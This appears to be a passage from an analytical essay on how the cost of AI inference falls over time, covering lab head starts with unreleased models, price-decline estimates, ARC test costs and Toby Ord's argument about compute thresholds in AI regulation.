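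The wait for GPT-6 Astra was shorter. OpenAI announced its solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, before the model was released, and ARC Prize published an outside test of it on September 3. These dates leave out the time OpenAI had the model before announcing anything. Sottiaux's remark that Astra moved some of OpenAI's plans forward by six months describes the model's value to the company, not how long the company had it. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, which would take away about an eighth of a head start as long as o3's.

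Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, with no public release date, so their head start lasts until outsiders can get an equally good model elsewhere. AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its security tests. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Both estimates are for ordinary budgets, though, and don't cover uses such as running 10,000 agents at once, which a home computer can't do.

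### From $100,000 to $1,000

Once a model is on sale, price limits who can use it heavily. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year.

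If a result costs C today, a buyer can spend B, and the price falls by a factor r each year, the buyer has to wait

T = ln(C/B) / ln r years.

If prices fall 13-fold each year, a result that costs $100,000 would cost $1,000 after about 1.8 years (ln 100 / ln 13). The customer price of the Navier–Stokes work would fall from $6.5 million to $1,000 in about 3.4 years.

An AI company pays only the compute cost of its own runs. If that cost is a fifth of the customer price, the formula implies that the company can afford a given run about seven and a half months before a customer with the same budget, in addition to any time it has the model before release.

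*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025 on the models that offered the most performance for the money. It also found that the rate varied greatly by level of performance.

| What was measured | Fall per year | Time from $100,000 to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
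| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 1.6 to 1.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, overall | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31-fold | 1.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years |

Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think this overstated the fall, partly because newer models use many more tokens per question.

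The price of a new AI capability falls fastest just after it appears. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the rate declines steadily between those two values, a result that costs $100,000 when first achieved will cost $1,000 after about 1.4 years. Falling from $1,000 to $10 then takes almost three more years, if the rate stays at 4.7-fold.

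Most, but not all, of this fall reduces the AI company's own costs. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to more efficient models and software and a 1.4-fold fall to cheaper hardware. Most of the small remainder seems to come from competition, which lowers the seller's margin. A lower margin reduces the price customers pay but not the company's cost of running its own model, so the company's price advantage over its customers shrinks.

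### Why one task may not follow the average

The price of a particular task tends to fall in steps. If no cheap model can do the task at all, cheaper tokens make no difference until a better cheap model comes out, and then the price may drop a hundredfold in a day. In FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, models below a certain level of capability can't do many of the tasks at all, so the price of a task could stay flat for two years and fall in the third.

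Developers also target benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles for the ARC test. Developers don't train models on a single company's supply-chain problem, so the price of solving it may fall more slowly than the price of solving a benchmark.

The averages also cover only the model's cost. If tokens became a hundred times cheaper, the HAWK attack would cost about $7,000, but the seven-round AES attack would still cost about $55,000 because people would have to check it. Tasks whose answers can be checked cheaply will therefore become affordable long before tasks that need an expert to read the answer.

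A company can also decline to sell AI for a particular task. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their latest cryptographic findings, and lower token prices will not lift those restrictions.

### The o3 record for two cents

Puzzles in the ARC test show a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December of that year, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query* that the six-attempt setting cost around $20 a task, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

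The dollar figures were estimates because OpenAI hadn't set a price for the model. *ARC-AGI-2* puts the two settings at $200 and $20,000 per task. ARC Prize recalculated them in December 2025, using the price of a later version of o3, and got $26 and $4,560. On those figures, the expensive setting cost $4,534 more per task and solved an additional 11.8% of the tasks, so each extra solution cost about $38,000. The puzzle solutions weren't worth that much in themselves, but they showed that the model could solve those tasks.

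ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that by July 31, 2026, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% at two cents a task, slightly better than o3's most expensive result. The price had fallen 1,300-fold in 19 months from the $26 a task of o3's cheaper setting, or about 86-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the $26 task would have cost about 42 cents. The price fell about 228,000-fold from o3's expensive setting, but much of that came from no longer making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle, at about $4.45 per attempt.

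The o3 model cost four or five times as much as a person, and the DeepSeek model that replaced it cost 1/250 as much as o3. This comparison somewhat overstates the trend, because developers had 19 months to train models on similar puzzles. But ARC Prize kept the scored puzzles private, so DeepSeek's model can't simply have gotten the answers from the internet.

### The best results get more expensive

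The cost of the best available result has risen while older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain that if the price of inference falls 10-fold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

New tests keep costs high. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the third version of the test at a cost of $26,000, while the first version had become almost free.

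A buyer with a fixed budget can fall further behind the record results even as prices drop. If the cost of setting a record triples each year, and the price of matching a given record then falls 13-fold a year, that buyer would wait about five months longer to afford a 2027 record than a 2026 one. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The difference was only 12% to 14% on competition mathematics and software tasks, so buyers with small budgets kept up fairly well. However, the software data are too sparse to support much of a conclusion, and all of the data predate the large runs of 2026.

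### Ord's argument about governance

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025 and revised that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, discusses what reliance on inference would mean for governments. It distinguishes companies that spend inference computing on users' requests from companies that spend it on training the next model.

If they spend it on requests, a new model has less immediate effect. A company that needs 100 times as much computing per task can do only 1% as many tasks with the same chips. The first systems to match people at some job might cost more than people's wages, which would give governments advance warning. The o3 preview fits this prediction. The 2026 results in mathematics and software mostly don't, since a solution to an open problem cost a few hundred dollars and the MirrorCode program cost at most 2.6% of what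 a person would have charged.

Ord's most practical concern is that laws use training compute to decide which models are dangerous. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and California's law uses 10^26. Ord suggests that a model trained with only 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. He cites an estimate that ten times the inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the training. Four tenfold increases in inference would then equal 81 to 10,000 times the training, so the smaller model would match one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 operations, which is above the EU's threshold even at the low end. But the estimate may not hold over so wide a range, and Ord acknowledges that gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

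A ten-cent query costs $1,000 when it uses 10,000 times the computing. That is too much for everyday use, but it would hardly stop someone who needs one dangerous answer. Similarly, Ord argues that having to pay for inference makes stealing a model less attractive to someone who wants to run it for millions of customers, but that theft remains attractive to someone planning a single attack. He therefore recommends that regulators judge a model by what it can do with a large budget.

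He also expects access to become unequal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the man on the street drink the same Coke, and said this was no longer true of AI. But in mathematics, money has so far mattered less than access to unreleased models.

Companies can also use expensive inference to train cheaper models. In iterated distillation and amplification, a company lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still reached 3,055. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation as a possible reason that the prices of the strongest capabilities fall fastest.

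If companies train language models this way, outsiders may not know how capable the best ones are, because the EU's rules apply only when a company puts a model on the market. Ord wants companies to disclose what their internal systems can do. The public learned what the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof could do only because OpenAI chose to publish.

### Expensive runs as an early warning

If prices keep falling, spending $100,000 on a task today shows what people may be able to do for $1,000 in about two years. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, used this to argue for more spending on AI testing. He said that thorough tests cost millions of dollars a year, but the capabilities they reveal soon become cheap for many users and are hard to prepare for without the tests.

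When prices fall 13-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the test budget gives testers about 11 more months of warning. Going from $1,000 to $100,000 per task therefore adds 1.8 years, which may be enough time to replace a weak signature scheme before many devices depend on it. When prices fall 75-fold a year, as they do at first, the same increase adds only 1.1 years.

Fields where answers are easy to check are a natural place to look for early uses of costly AI, because developers can test many attempts there and train models on the successful ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued after the Riemann proof that its methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium. The uranium isn't yet a weapon, but the same process could enrich it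 further.

Part of AI research fits Yudkowsky's description, because training speed is easy to measure. But testing an idea on a large model requires expensive experiments, which a proof doesn't need, and research taste is hard to score. His argument is therefore strongest for the parts that companies can measure on small, cheap models, and progress on those parts may be enough to speed up the rest considerably.

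Success on proofs may not predict much about performance on work where feedback is slow or vague. In mid-November 2026, the same week that Alpöge finished and released the Riemann proof, Epoch AI published a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the models met the standard it sets for employees, even though Fable and Astra led its index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the leading models should have passed if success on proofs predicted general ability well. Drug trials and long-range forecasts give even less feedback than office work.

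The signal is also hard to plan around because people don't believe it beforehand and many exaggerate it afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that in July, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Within a week of the proof, a betting market's odds of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. He considers the new figure an overreaction.

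Some capabilities are also cheap from the start, with no expensive phase to give people warning. AI systems matched professional forecasters for a few dollars per question. A full attack on AISI's simulated network with Mythos Preview cost about $425 per run, which many attackers could already afford. In these cases, the warning came from early access to the model, which only the company and its chosen partners had.

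### The pull of cheap mass use

The largest early economic effects of AI may come from ordinary use, even if expensive runs show what AI will be able to do. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that much useful work needs a good-enough model that someone can run thousands of times, for example to read every paper on a topic. In a hypothetical case, a cheap model that saves 100 million people one dollar a week would be worth $5.2 billion a year, as much as 52 answers worth $100 million each.

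Very large runs almost certainly account for a small share of Anthropic's revenue, though outsiders can't calculate the figure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Sacra's ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of that spending, its revenue was about $17 billion. OpenAI's whole effort on the Millennium problems would have cost a customer $15 million, and Anthropic would have to sell more than 1,000 runs of that size per quarter to earn its revenue that way.

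Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, and that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if they run on cheap models. He adds that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast. That spending consists mostly of many moderate bills, like the $600 of inference that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use as much inference in 25 working days as the whole Millennium effort.
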